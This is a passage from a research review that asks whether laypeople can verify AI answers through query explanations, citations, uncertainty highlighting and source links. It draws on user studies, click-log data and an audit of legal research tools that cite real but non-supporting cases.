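| o3-mini | 71% | 77% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 67% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 85% | 33% |

Many summaries failed only because they left out a year. This omission caused more than four-fifths of the DeepSeek reasoner's failures, and accepting those summaries would raise its score from 73 to at least 95 percent. But a missing year can matter a great deal to someone who reads only the summary. If a user asks for all of an actor's films and the query keeps only those released after 2020, a summary without the year hides the mistake.

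The rates for planted faults probably overstate how well the models check queries. Some of the faults were absurd, such as a query for films that an actor "likes to eat", and all five models flagged every query with a nonsensical relation. Reversed relations are a more realistic error. Only o1-preview and the DeepSeek reasoner caught all of those, although every model had been told to look for them and given an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summary was wrong for every query with a reversed relation. On the other hand, the models did worst on queries that omitted a node's type and gave the node a misleading name. Cypher allows this, so some of those misses are arguably not errors.

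False alarms are a particular problem for laypeople, who can't tell whether a warning is justified. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 7 of the 15 correct queries, though 15 queries are too few to rank the models.

The paper's first author scored all the outputs by hand. No one who didn't know Cypher took part, so the test measures how accurate the explanations were, not whether they would help a layperson.

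### Corrections in ordinary language

A user who notices a problem in a query still has to get it fixed. Pusch and colleagues tested this step with 14 models, including the newer GPT-5.2, on two real knowledge graphs. Each model wrote a query for a question, and if the query was wrong, a researcher gave the model at most two corrections in plain English.

The first graph linked mathematical software and datasets to their authors. Across nine questions and 14 models, 86 of 126 queries were right at the first attempt, and 105 were right after at most two corrections. The second graph held records from a long-term study of spotted hyenas in Tanzania. Biologists from that study wrote five questions before the graph existed. Only 12 of 70 queries were right at first, and 30 were right after corrections. GPT-5.2 answered one of the five questions correctly at first and four after corrections, while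 six of the smaller models answered none even with help.

One question was what proportion of cubs had fathers that stayed in the clan where they themselves were born. A model's query counted fathers whose current clan was also their birth clan. The correction was that such a male might have left, fathered the cub and come back. A biologist who can't read Cypher could have written this if an explanation made clear which two clans the query compared. In an example from the mathematics graph, the correction was that the "has_author" relationship was the wrong way around, which few people would write without having read the query.

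The first author wrote the hyena corrections, using the biologists' detailed explanations of what they meant. A colleague had also answered the hyena questions separately with other software. So the trials show that models can often use a good correction, but they don't show that ordinary users would notice the error or know what to ask for.

### Crowd workers and single tables

*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) describes an experiment with 35 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The only requirements were being over 18 and living in an English-speaking country. Each worker received 20 questions about tables from Wikipedia. For each question, they saw seven candidate queries, each with highlighted table cells and a clumsy but readable description, such as "value in column Year where column Country is Greece". They had to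 choose the right query or indicate that none was right.

The workers succeeded 78.4 percent of the time. When they saw only the formal queries, they couldn't identify the right ones.

The candidates included a correct query in 392 of the 700 trials, and workers found it in 312 of those (80 percent). The other 308 trials had no correct candidate. If the paper's overall success rate counts trials, as its text describes, workers correctly rejected all seven candidates in about 237 of these 308 trials and accepted a wrong query in the remaining 71 or so (about 23 percent).

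Checking the answer is not enough, because a flawed query can still return the correct answer. In one example, the task was to find the last year a soccer team played in the USL A-League. One query found the latest year in the rows for that league, while another found the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the "Open Cup" column. Both returned the correct answer, 2004. The second would probably give a wrong answer for another team, and its description makes the mistake obvious.

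The researchers also compared two groups of ten workers to measure the effect of the highlighting. Workers given both descriptions and highlighted cells took 16.2 minutes on average for 20 questions, while those given only descriptions took 24.7. Both groups were equally accurate. Highlighting shows which cells a query used but not the rule that selected them. In a table of footballers, for instance, "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" highlight the same cells because no player has 17 games or more.

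### Students who judged and repaired SQL

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a system that describes each part of an SQL query in a numbered line of plain English. The system uses fixed rules, so "SELECT" always becomes "Return", and it lists the steps in the order the database runs them. A user who finds a mistaken step rewrites it in their own words, and the system changes only that part of the query.

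*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended this design. When a user points to a column's name in the explanation, the program highlights that column in the data. Clicking a step shows the records that remain after it. In the paper's example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022 and sees a step that keeps only the records from January. She changes this to January through March and adds the missing year.

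In each experiment, university students used the new system and two older tools: DIY, which offers corrections in drop-down menus, and MISP, which asks multiple-choice questions. They had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks. In the STEPS experiment, 24 people, ten of whom had never used SQL, got an average of 5.7 tasks right with STEPS, 3.5 with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. The SQLucid experiment had 30 participants.

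| Experience with SQL | Participants | Tasks right with MISP | With DIY | With SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Knew the basics | 10 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Fluent | 5 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

People who did not know SQL did almost as well with SQLucid as fluent users did. The system's first query was right in only 48 percent of tasks, but participants ended with a correct query in 85 percent of the tasks they completed and accepted a wrong one in the other 15 percent. With DIY, they accepted a wrong query in 33 percent of completed tasks, even though they rated their confidence in its queries at 5.3 out of 7 on average.

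DIY also explains queries step by step, so explanations alone do not account for these gains. Much of the difference probably comes from being able to edit any step. In a smaller test with eight people, four of whom had never used SQL, the researchers removed SQLucid's highlighting and intermediate results. With only the text, participants completed 4.9 tasks on average, 82 percent of them correctly, compared with 6.4 tasks and 84 percent for the full version. With so few participants, that accuracy gap amounts to about one task. The extra features clearly made people faster and more confident, but there is little sign that they helped people catch more errors.

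Even someone who knows databases can miss an error in how a query refers to the data. One of the SQLucid researchers used the system for 100 tasks and got 89 right. In one of the failures, the query filtered for people whose citizenship was "French", which would look fine to almost anyone, but the database stored it as "France".

The two experiments may not be independent. Both papers report that participants completed 5.4 tasks with DIY and 3.0 with MISP, and both quote a nearly identical remark from a participant labelled P12. Treating them as one line of evidence is safer than treating one as a replication of the other.

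### An experiment that found no benefit

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), Ning, Tian and colleagues gave 26 people 45 minutes to repair as many wrong SQL queries as they could. Nine of them had little or no experience with SQL. Each query came with one randomly assigned kind of help.

| Help | Repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct editing of the SQL | 55% | 110 seconds |
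| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue with a chatbot (MISP) | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants still liked the explanations, and half of them ranked DIY as the most useful option.

The analysis may have hidden a benefit for beginners. If a participant ignored the help, the researchers counted the task as one without help. Experienced users ignored the step-by-step explanations in 47 percent of tasks, while beginners ignored them in 14 percent. The "no help" row therefore includes a disproportionate number of tasks done by experienced users, which would raise its score.

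It is uncertain whether people repair local mistakes more easily than mistakes that involve several database tables. Ning and colleagues conclude that they do. In one set of their results, participants fixed 61 percent of wrong values but only 48 percent of bad joins, which would fit the library example. However, another table in the same paper gives 33 percent for wrong values and 40 percent for joins.

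### Predicting an answer and spotting a wrong one

*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) presents Plan-of-SQLs, a method that divides a question into smaller steps than the other systems do. A model first writes a plan in plain language, in which each step may contain at most one condition on one column. The model then turns each step into SQL, and the program displays the table after every step with the relevant cells highlighted.

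Thirty-two computer science students saw a table, a statement about it and an explanation, but not the model's answer. They had to predict whether the model would label the statement true or false. They were right 93 percent of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and 84 percent of the time when the explanation was a single SQL command. With two other methods, they were right 84 and 87 percent of the time.

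Predicting what a system will answer is different from noticing that the answer is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested error-spotting only with AI judges, which correctly accepted or rejected 72 to 80 percent of answers to the same kind of question. Plan-of-SQLs gets 78 to 83 percent of questions of this kind right. If the answers in this test were about as accurate, a judge that accepted every answer would have scored at least as well as most of the AI judges. The students' result is good evidence that the steps are easy to follow, but the paper provides little evidence that they expose errors.

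### How little evidence there is about non-experts

The STEPS and SQLucid experiments included at most 29 people who had never used SQL. All were from universities, and some may have been counted twice. Ning and colleagues tested another nine beginners, some of whom had seen SQL before. The crowd workers come closest to the general public, but they worked with single tables, where a bad join cannot occur. None of these experiments tested whether laypeople can check a Cypher query or an answer from a knowledge graph.

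The tasks were also easier than everyday use in one way, because participants compared each query with a task the researchers had written. People with their own questions may not have decided exactly what they mean. For example, someone who asks about a library's "new books" may not have considered whether they mean newly published or new to the library. Seeing the step "keep books published this year" could prompt them to decide, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

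The systems in these studies also made many more mistakes than current ones. Participants who found an error in about half of their tasks had good reason to read every step, but people may read less carefully when nine out of ten queries are right. The evidence suggests that many people can follow plain descriptions of fairly simple queries, but it does not show how many errors they would catch in a current system.

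### When the same model writes and explains the query

In Pusch and colleagues' system, the model that wrote the query also explains it. If the query rests on a false assumption, such as that the graph links authors to publications, the explanation may repeat the error instead of revealing it. The test with 90 queries does not measure this risk, because the researchers, not the model, wrote the queries and planted the faults.

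A second model might help check the query, but the questions that mislead the first model may also mislead the second. Ning and colleagues compared four systems with different designs, one of them based on GPT-4, and found that they made errors on a common set of questions and in similar proportions across error types.

The explanation can also describe what the model intended rather than what the query does. In Plan-of-SQLs, the reader sees each step in plain language, but the database runs the SQL that the model wrote from it, and the two can differ. The highlighted cells reduce this risk because they come from running the SQL. If a query fails to run, however, a language model answers the question directly, and the steps do not explain the answer. This happened for 3 percent of questions in one test set and 14 percent in another.

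Fixed rules, like those in STEPS, avoid this problem because they translate the query as written, regardless of what it was meant to do. But an accurate translation can still be uninformative. The SQLucid illustration includes the step "Merge data in table flight and table travel", which does not show which columns the database matched or whether they were the right ones. To check, the user has to open the merged table and compare a few rows with the originals.

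Pusch and colleagues have a good reason to hide the user's question from the model that explains a query. A model that knows the question could repeat it as the description, and every query would appear correct. Hiding the schema is harder to justify, since the model needs it to tell whether a relation points the right way. An ordinary program can also check this, as Chen and Ozsoy's does before it runs a query. Neither check would have caught the graphclust mistake, because the query was valid and only the user knew which graphclust they meant.

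## Do people open the sources, and do they judge answers better when they do?

The students and crowd workers who checked database queries knew their task was to find mistakes. People who ask a chatbot or a search engine a question usually just want the answer, and nobody has told them to check it. A link can help them catch an error only if they open it and notice that the page contradicts the answer.

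### How often people follow a link

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used an app to record the web addresses that 900 consenting US adults visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 percent of which produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked one of its links in 1 percent of visits, even though 88 percent of the summaries cited at least three sources.

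Pew Research Center's method misses some clicks. Pew reran each search in April to see which links the summary contained, and counted a click only if the next address the person visited matched one of the first three. Clicks on later links, or on links that had vanished by April, did not count. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, and some may have done so to check the summary.

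On pages without a summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. Google shows summaries mostly for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway, so this alone does not prove that summaries discourage clicking. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. In January and February 2026, more than a thousand volunteers installed a browser extension. It hid Google's AI Overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and changed nothing for another 396. When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. These figures include clicks on links anywhere on the page, so the overview's own links did not make up for the lost visits.

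In both studies, people opened fewer pages when an overview was present, but the click rates were very different. In the experiment, 28 percent of searches with an overview led to at least one outside click, compared with about 9 percent in the Pew data. The gap is just as wide for searches without an overview (50 against 15 percent), so it probably comes from how each team recruited people and counted clicks.

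Chatbot users rarely check citations either. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The researchers counted an answer as checked if the person moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8 percent). Of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to cross one of five numbers than a single one.

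In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge how accurate the answers were. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time with every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Twelve people are too few to rank the systems, but they looked at few references even though their task was to assess accuracy. Their average satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

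People checked sources much more often in other experiments. In an online experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked links in 25.8 percent of the answers that had them. In a smaller study, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while they questioned ChatGPT, and they checked the sources 63.8 percent of the time. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave people difficult medical questions with an AI answer, links and a Google search panel on the same screen. Participants who saw the plain answer opened links for about 56 percent of questions.

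| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches, Pew Research Center | Visiting a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| People's own questions to a chatbot, Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Difficult factual questions online, Kim and colleagues | Opening at least one link | 25.8% of answers |
| Medical questions with search tools beside them, Villavicencio and colleagues | Opening a link | 56% of questions |
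| Questions on a video call with a researcher, Kim and colleagues | Checking a source | 63.8% of answers with sources |

The settings differ in several ways, so the table cannot show which difference matters. It fits the common-sense view that people check more when a question is hard or important, the tools are easy to reach and someone is watching. Some participants in the medical study said they checked because AI had given them wrong answers before. The 1 percent figure comes closest to ordinary use, but it does not measure carelessness, because many everyday searches need no checking and browsing data cannot separate those from searches in which a wrong answer would do harm.

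### What people say and what they type

Surveys suggest that people check AI output more often than the logs indicate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI systems told them. It also cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

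A third of users and 1 percent of visits do not necessarily conflict. Someone who checks only the one answer in fifty that matters may honestly call that regular checking. Ryser and colleagues found signs of this in their survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. About 11 percent described adjusting their trust to the situation, and one wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%." But people also tend to overstate habits that make them look careful. No study here asked people about their checking and then logged what the same people did over weeks of normal use.

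A user can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied this in two public collections of real conversations. Biswas and Lin had a language model classify what users typed right after an answer, and kept 368,644 exchanges in which the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. In 28.7 percent of these, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer.

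That rate is far higher than the rate of clicking, but a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim, so the second answer is not independent evidence. A small group of conversations also contains a large share of the questioning. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the tenth with the most questioning had a query or objection in over 70 percent of those exchanges.

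Biswas and Lin also compared how often the chatbots invoked an outside authority with how often they gave users something to open. Phrases that refer to research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9 percent of the answers, and written web addresses appeared in 1.33 percent. Only about two-thirds of the cases flagged by the phrase-detection program were genuine. Correcting for this lowers the first figure to about 21 percent, still 16 times the second.

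The 1.33 percent is a poor measure of how often users could see a link, because the saved conversations leave out part of what was on the screen. Only 0.5 percent of the saved answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contain a written web address, but each answer that Kim and colleagues collected from Perplexity in 2024 came with five to ten sources. About 40 percent of the saved Perplexity answers that were worded as if they cited something had no address or other record of a source.

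The records also contain no clicks and no browsing outside the chat, so a user who read the original report, found that it agreed and went on to the next question counts as having accepted the answer without checking. The study leaves out the last answer in each conversation because the user never replied to it. It is therefore better evidence about how answers are worded than about whether users check them. Phrases such as "according to experts" are common, and on their own they give a reader nothing to check.

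### Links and trust

Most people don't open the links, so links could affect them mainly by being there. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches on public issues, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw the answers with links and others without, and all rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

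Links raised trust, and did so more among people with less education. They had a clear effect for three of the nine searches (inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs that AI might replace) and none for the other six. Within the group that had links, ratings did not differ between answers with valid references and answers with invented, broken or otherwise invalid ones.

The result means that a system can earn extra trust with references that nobody could use. Most participants probably never found out that the links were broken, because a broken link looks the same as a working one until someone clicks it. The result is therefore not evidence that people forgive broken links.

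Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, from an average of 7.7 out of 10 with no citation to 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. But in their experiment the quality of the citations appeared to matter. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, they estimated that citations added 0.39 points to trust, but that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random ones taken from other people's questions.

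By this estimate, answers with random citations scored 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The claim in the paper's summary that citations raise trust even when they are random is based on this gap. With roughly a thousand answers in each group, the gap could easily be chance. The paper's only direct comparison covers random citations that people had checked. Those answers scored slightly lower than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73), but the difference was not statistically significant.

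The lower trust in random citations is also hard to explain. Participants saw only numbers unless they moved the mouse over them, which they did for about one answer in ten. For the rest, random citations looked the same as relevant ones. Answers whose random citations were checked had an average rating of 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. If a tenth of the answers lost 0.6 points, the group's average would fall by only 0.06, much less than the observed 0.27. The remainder may reflect chance differences between the 87 people who received random citations and the 110 who received relevant ones. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

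I would therefore give more weight to Li and Aral on this point, because their sample was much larger, everyone rated the same nine searches, and each person in the group with links saw both good and bad references. Both experiments support the claim that references raise trust on average, but neither gives strong evidence that readers adjust for references they have not looked at.

The two experiments also differ on how trust relates to checking sources. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked the ones they already doubted. In Li and Aral's, people who trusted AI answers more clicked more and spent less time on the page. People can click out of doubt or out of interest in the subject, so the number of clicks is an unreliable measure of how critical they are.

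Some readers also take a link as an account of how the system arrived at its answer. In the video-call study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's responses described this at least roughly. The three who rejected the idea outright all knew a lot about language models. Two of the nine pointed to the sources, and one said a citation implies, "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". That implication is false for any system that searches for links after writing the answer.

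### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Trust ratings cannot show whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Kim and colleagues tested whether people do so in August 2024 with 308 US adults. Each person used a fictional AI called Theta to help answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had written Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT, added links from Perplexity, and made half the answers wrong. They did not tell participants how often Theta was right.

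Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web themselves. The table gives the percentage of questions they got right. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| What Theta provided | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
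| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

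That still left more than two-thirds of people with the wrong answer. The questions were deliberately hard, and in a pilot test fewer than half of people answered each one correctly without help. When Theta was wrong, links helped some people find the error, but they also raised the group's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though most of its answers were still wrong.

Including links with some answers also led some participants to distrust answers without them. In their comments at the end, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Theta was right just as often without links as with them, so rejecting answers that lacked links would have meant rejecting correct ones as well.

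### Who clicked, and what it did for them

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that included links. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time if they opened a link, 24.2 percent if they had links but opened none, and 19.5 percent if they had no links.

People who opened a source were about 13 points more accurate, but this doesn't show that opening it caused the difference, because they chose for themselves whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful in general, or more suspicious of that particular answer, and would then have done better even if the source hadn't helped them. To measure the effect of reading a source, researchers would have to choose at random who opens one.

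Clicking explains only part of the links' benefit. If people who didn't click had done no better than people without links, accuracy when the AI was wrong would have risen by about 4 points instead of the 8 observed (averaged over responses with and without an explanation). Seeing the addresses, such as one on the CIA's website, may have prompted some people to reconsider, and part of the difference may be chance.

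The 37 percent figure is more worrying, because it means that people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63 percent of the time. The pages were rarely the problem. Kim and colleagues found that all the links were real and relevant and tended to give accurate information, though the researchers could not verify every statement. Some participants may have glanced at a long page and missed the relevant line, while others may have found it and trusted Theta anyway.

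The video-call study had a better result, with far fewer people. Participants gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and saw the mistake. In another 4 cases, people checked sources and still agreed with a wrong answer.

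Real systems will often help readers less than Theta did. Theta's wrong answers came with pages that tended to contain the right information, so anyone who read them could discover the error. The audits of cited sources found that many real citations lead to pages that do not settle the question. Readers learn little from such a page about whether the answer is true, and the link may make them trust the answer more if they don't open it.

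### Does an explanation help only if it makes checking easier?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a general account of results like these in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Suppose a chatbot tells a resident that the library closes at 4 p.m. on Saturday and adds that many libraries shorten their hours at weekends. The added remark makes the answer sound reasonable, but the resident still can't tell whether it is right. If the chatbot instead shows the line from the library's page that gives the Saturday hours, the resident can check the answer in seconds.

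Theta's explanations fit this argument well. Most were fluent paragraphs that agreed with the answer and gave the reader no independent way to test it. They made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can see from those two numbers that the share is about half.

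People who saw one of the contradictory explanations were right 30.3 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for those who saw consistent ones. The contradictory explanations helped more because people could use them to catch the error. The evidence is limited, since the three contradictions arose by accident and each belongs to a particular question. Nearly 70 percent of the people who were shown a contradiction still agreed with Theta, although it was visible without a click.

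So making an error easy to check is not enough, because people also have to look and be willing to overrule the system. Most people who had the links, for example, did not use them.

The argument is harder to make for an AI that is usually right. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had reacted to each kind of response as they did, they would have answered 63 percent of questions correctly with the answer alone, 69 percent with links but no explanation, and 72 percent with an explanation. The explanation would have helped more than the links just by persuading people to accept more answers, without making any of them easier to check.

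This does not refute Fok and Weld, who ask whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Anyone who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 90 percent of the time would score 90 percent, better than any of those figures. Persuasion can bring people closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it they have to reject some of its wrong answers while keeping the right ones. In the actual experiment, people with links alone averaged 52.6 percent, barely above Theta's 50 percent.

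The medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues is more encouraging. The AI was again right on half the questions, and people who saw the plain answer got 65.7 percent right. They had links and a search panel and used them often, which is probably why they did better than the AI. But every group had these tools, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from checking. All the participants had university degrees, and the researchers had screened them for experience with language models.

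### Marking the parts that may be wrong

Checking every claim takes time, so some designers try to direct readers to the claims that most need checking. A system can estimate the uncertainty of each part of an answer and mark the doubtful parts.

Li and Aral tested two kinds of highlighting, one that marked lower-confidence text in orange and one that also marked high-confidence text in green. Both lowered trust in the answer as a whole compared with unmarked text, and orange alone lowered it more. Lower trust is useful only if people trust wrong answers less, and a trust rating for a contested political question cannot show whether they do.

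Hedged answers may prompt users to ask a few more questions. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the odds that a user would request support rather than simply carry on were about 10 percent higher when the answer contained hedges, such as expressions of doubt. The hedges may not have caused this, because hedged answers may also have been worse or concerned harder questions.

Villavicencio and colleagues measured accuracy as well as behaviour. They divided 192 people into four groups and gave each person eight medical questions with the same AI answers. The first group saw the answers without any marks. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the third saw individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about them. The fourth saw the answer as a diagram, with a central claim connected to arguments for and against it, each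 with its own score.

| Uncertainty marks | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scores for arguments for and against | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the marks improved accuracy. Word-level shading, which marked doubtful words, raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. Most of the text had little or no shading, and readers may have taken this as a sign that it was correct. The absence of a mark is weak evidence of correctness, because language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

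People who saw the diagram, by contrast, were less likely to open links than people who saw no marks (32 against 56 percent) and searched the web less (25 against 34 percent). They more often reported relying on the AI, and one explained the lack of checking by saying, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". The size of the drop in clicking is uncertain, because the paper also splits this group's clicks by whether the AI was right and gives rates of 12 and 20 percent, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 32. But there probably was a drop, since the participants' own reports agree with the logs.

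The diagram in this experiment showed arguments for and against an answer, a possible remedy for one-sided answers. The model that wrote the answer also wrote and scored the arguments, so the diagram gave people more of the model's output to examine and may have left them feeling that they had already checked. It did not save them a significant amount of time, and they judged the answers no better. It also lowered their confidence in their own answers from 4.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The study does not test arguments drawn from separate documents, with a link to each, which could work quite differently.

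The three kinds of marks differed in more than their level of detail, so level of detail may not have caused the differences in results. The word-level scores came from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, while the other two came from asking the model how uncertain it was. The displays also looked very different. The researchers chose this deliberately, because real systems produce these scores in different ways.

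### Bringing the evidence to the reader

If people rarely open links, a system could show them the relevant words anyway, for example by quoting the supporting sentence beside the claim or by opening the page at the supporting passage and highlighting it. By Fok and Weld's argument, this should help more than an uncertainty score, because it gives the reader the evidence itself.

The case for showing a quoted or highlighted passage instead of a bare link is indirect, because none of the experiments on prose answers described here compared the two. It rests partly on effort. Participants in the Theta experiment spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they did not, and a quotation would remove most of that extra minute. In the study by Ouyang and Narechania, people hovered over references more often than they clicked them, and seven of the nine chatbots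 responded to hovering, often by showing a small preview. Including the supporting sentence in the preview would therefore show it to readers who never open the page.

In the experiment with Wikipedia tables, highlighted cells made checking quicker but not more reliable, and highlighted passages may do the same. Quicker checking would still be useful, because people may check more often when it takes less time. The experiment could not test this, because its workers had to check every query.

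Position may also matter. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, since people were slightly less likely to click on sources when they had an explanation to read (25.0 percent, against 28.2 percent without one), though this difference could be due to chance. All nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 put references inside the text. Six also listed them in a sidebar, and two of the nine placed them before the answer. The study had 12 students, and the systems differed in many other respects, so it can't show whether readers of those two were more likely to look at the references.

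## Can an answer be wrong when every claim traces to a real source?

Suppose a reader does what few people do and opens every link beside an answer, and each link leads to a real page. To conclude from this that the answer is right, the reader needs a longer argument:

1. Every claim in the answer leads to a real source.
2. Each source supports the claim attached to it.
3. What the sources contain is true, up to date and applicable to the case in hand.
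4. The evidence left out would not change the conclusion.
5. The conclusion follows from the claims.

Tracing a claim to a real source is only the first step. The audits of cited sources tested the second, whether the source supports the claim, and found failure rates ranging from a tenth of claims to most of them. Researchers have measured the other three steps far less, probably because a program can compare a claim with a page much more easily than it can tell whether the page is true or what the search missed.

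### Real cases that do not carry the point

In law, a court decision supports an argument only if it is still good law, applies in the place and court in question, and decided the point at issue. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) judged three commercial legal research tools by this standard: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve legal documents before they write, and LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

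The researchers registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no source for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate, with valid sources | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
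|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucinated share is about 21 percent for Lexis+ AI and roughly 45 percent for each of the other two tools.

These rates are weak evidence about the same products today, because the tests took place in spring 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The researchers also chose difficult questions and failed any answer that contained a single error. This scoring rule put Westlaw at a disadvantage, because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The individual errors are more useful than the rates, because many involve a real case that anyone can open.

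Westlaw's tool, for example, wrote that the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool wrote that a court had recognized players' rights in things they made in the online game Second Life. The cited passage mentions those rights, but the court is describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced. A checker that looked for matching words would probably have accepted this citation.

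When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because its search matched the plaintiff's name. Magesh and colleagues point out that if a working link to a real case were enough, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as free of hallucinations.

A source can also be correct but not apply to the question. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in the tax court. In 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, Magesh and colleagues found an authority that did not apply because it came from the wrong court or place, concerned the wrong statute, or was no longer good law. They note that computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" if it agrees with the documents the system retrieved, even if those documents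 are irrelevant, so an answer about tax deadlines could count as grounded.

### Sources that used to be right

Some of the tools' errors would be obvious to anyone who opened the link. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law, but cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. Ask Practical Law AI applied a standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022, though one of the three articles it cited mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

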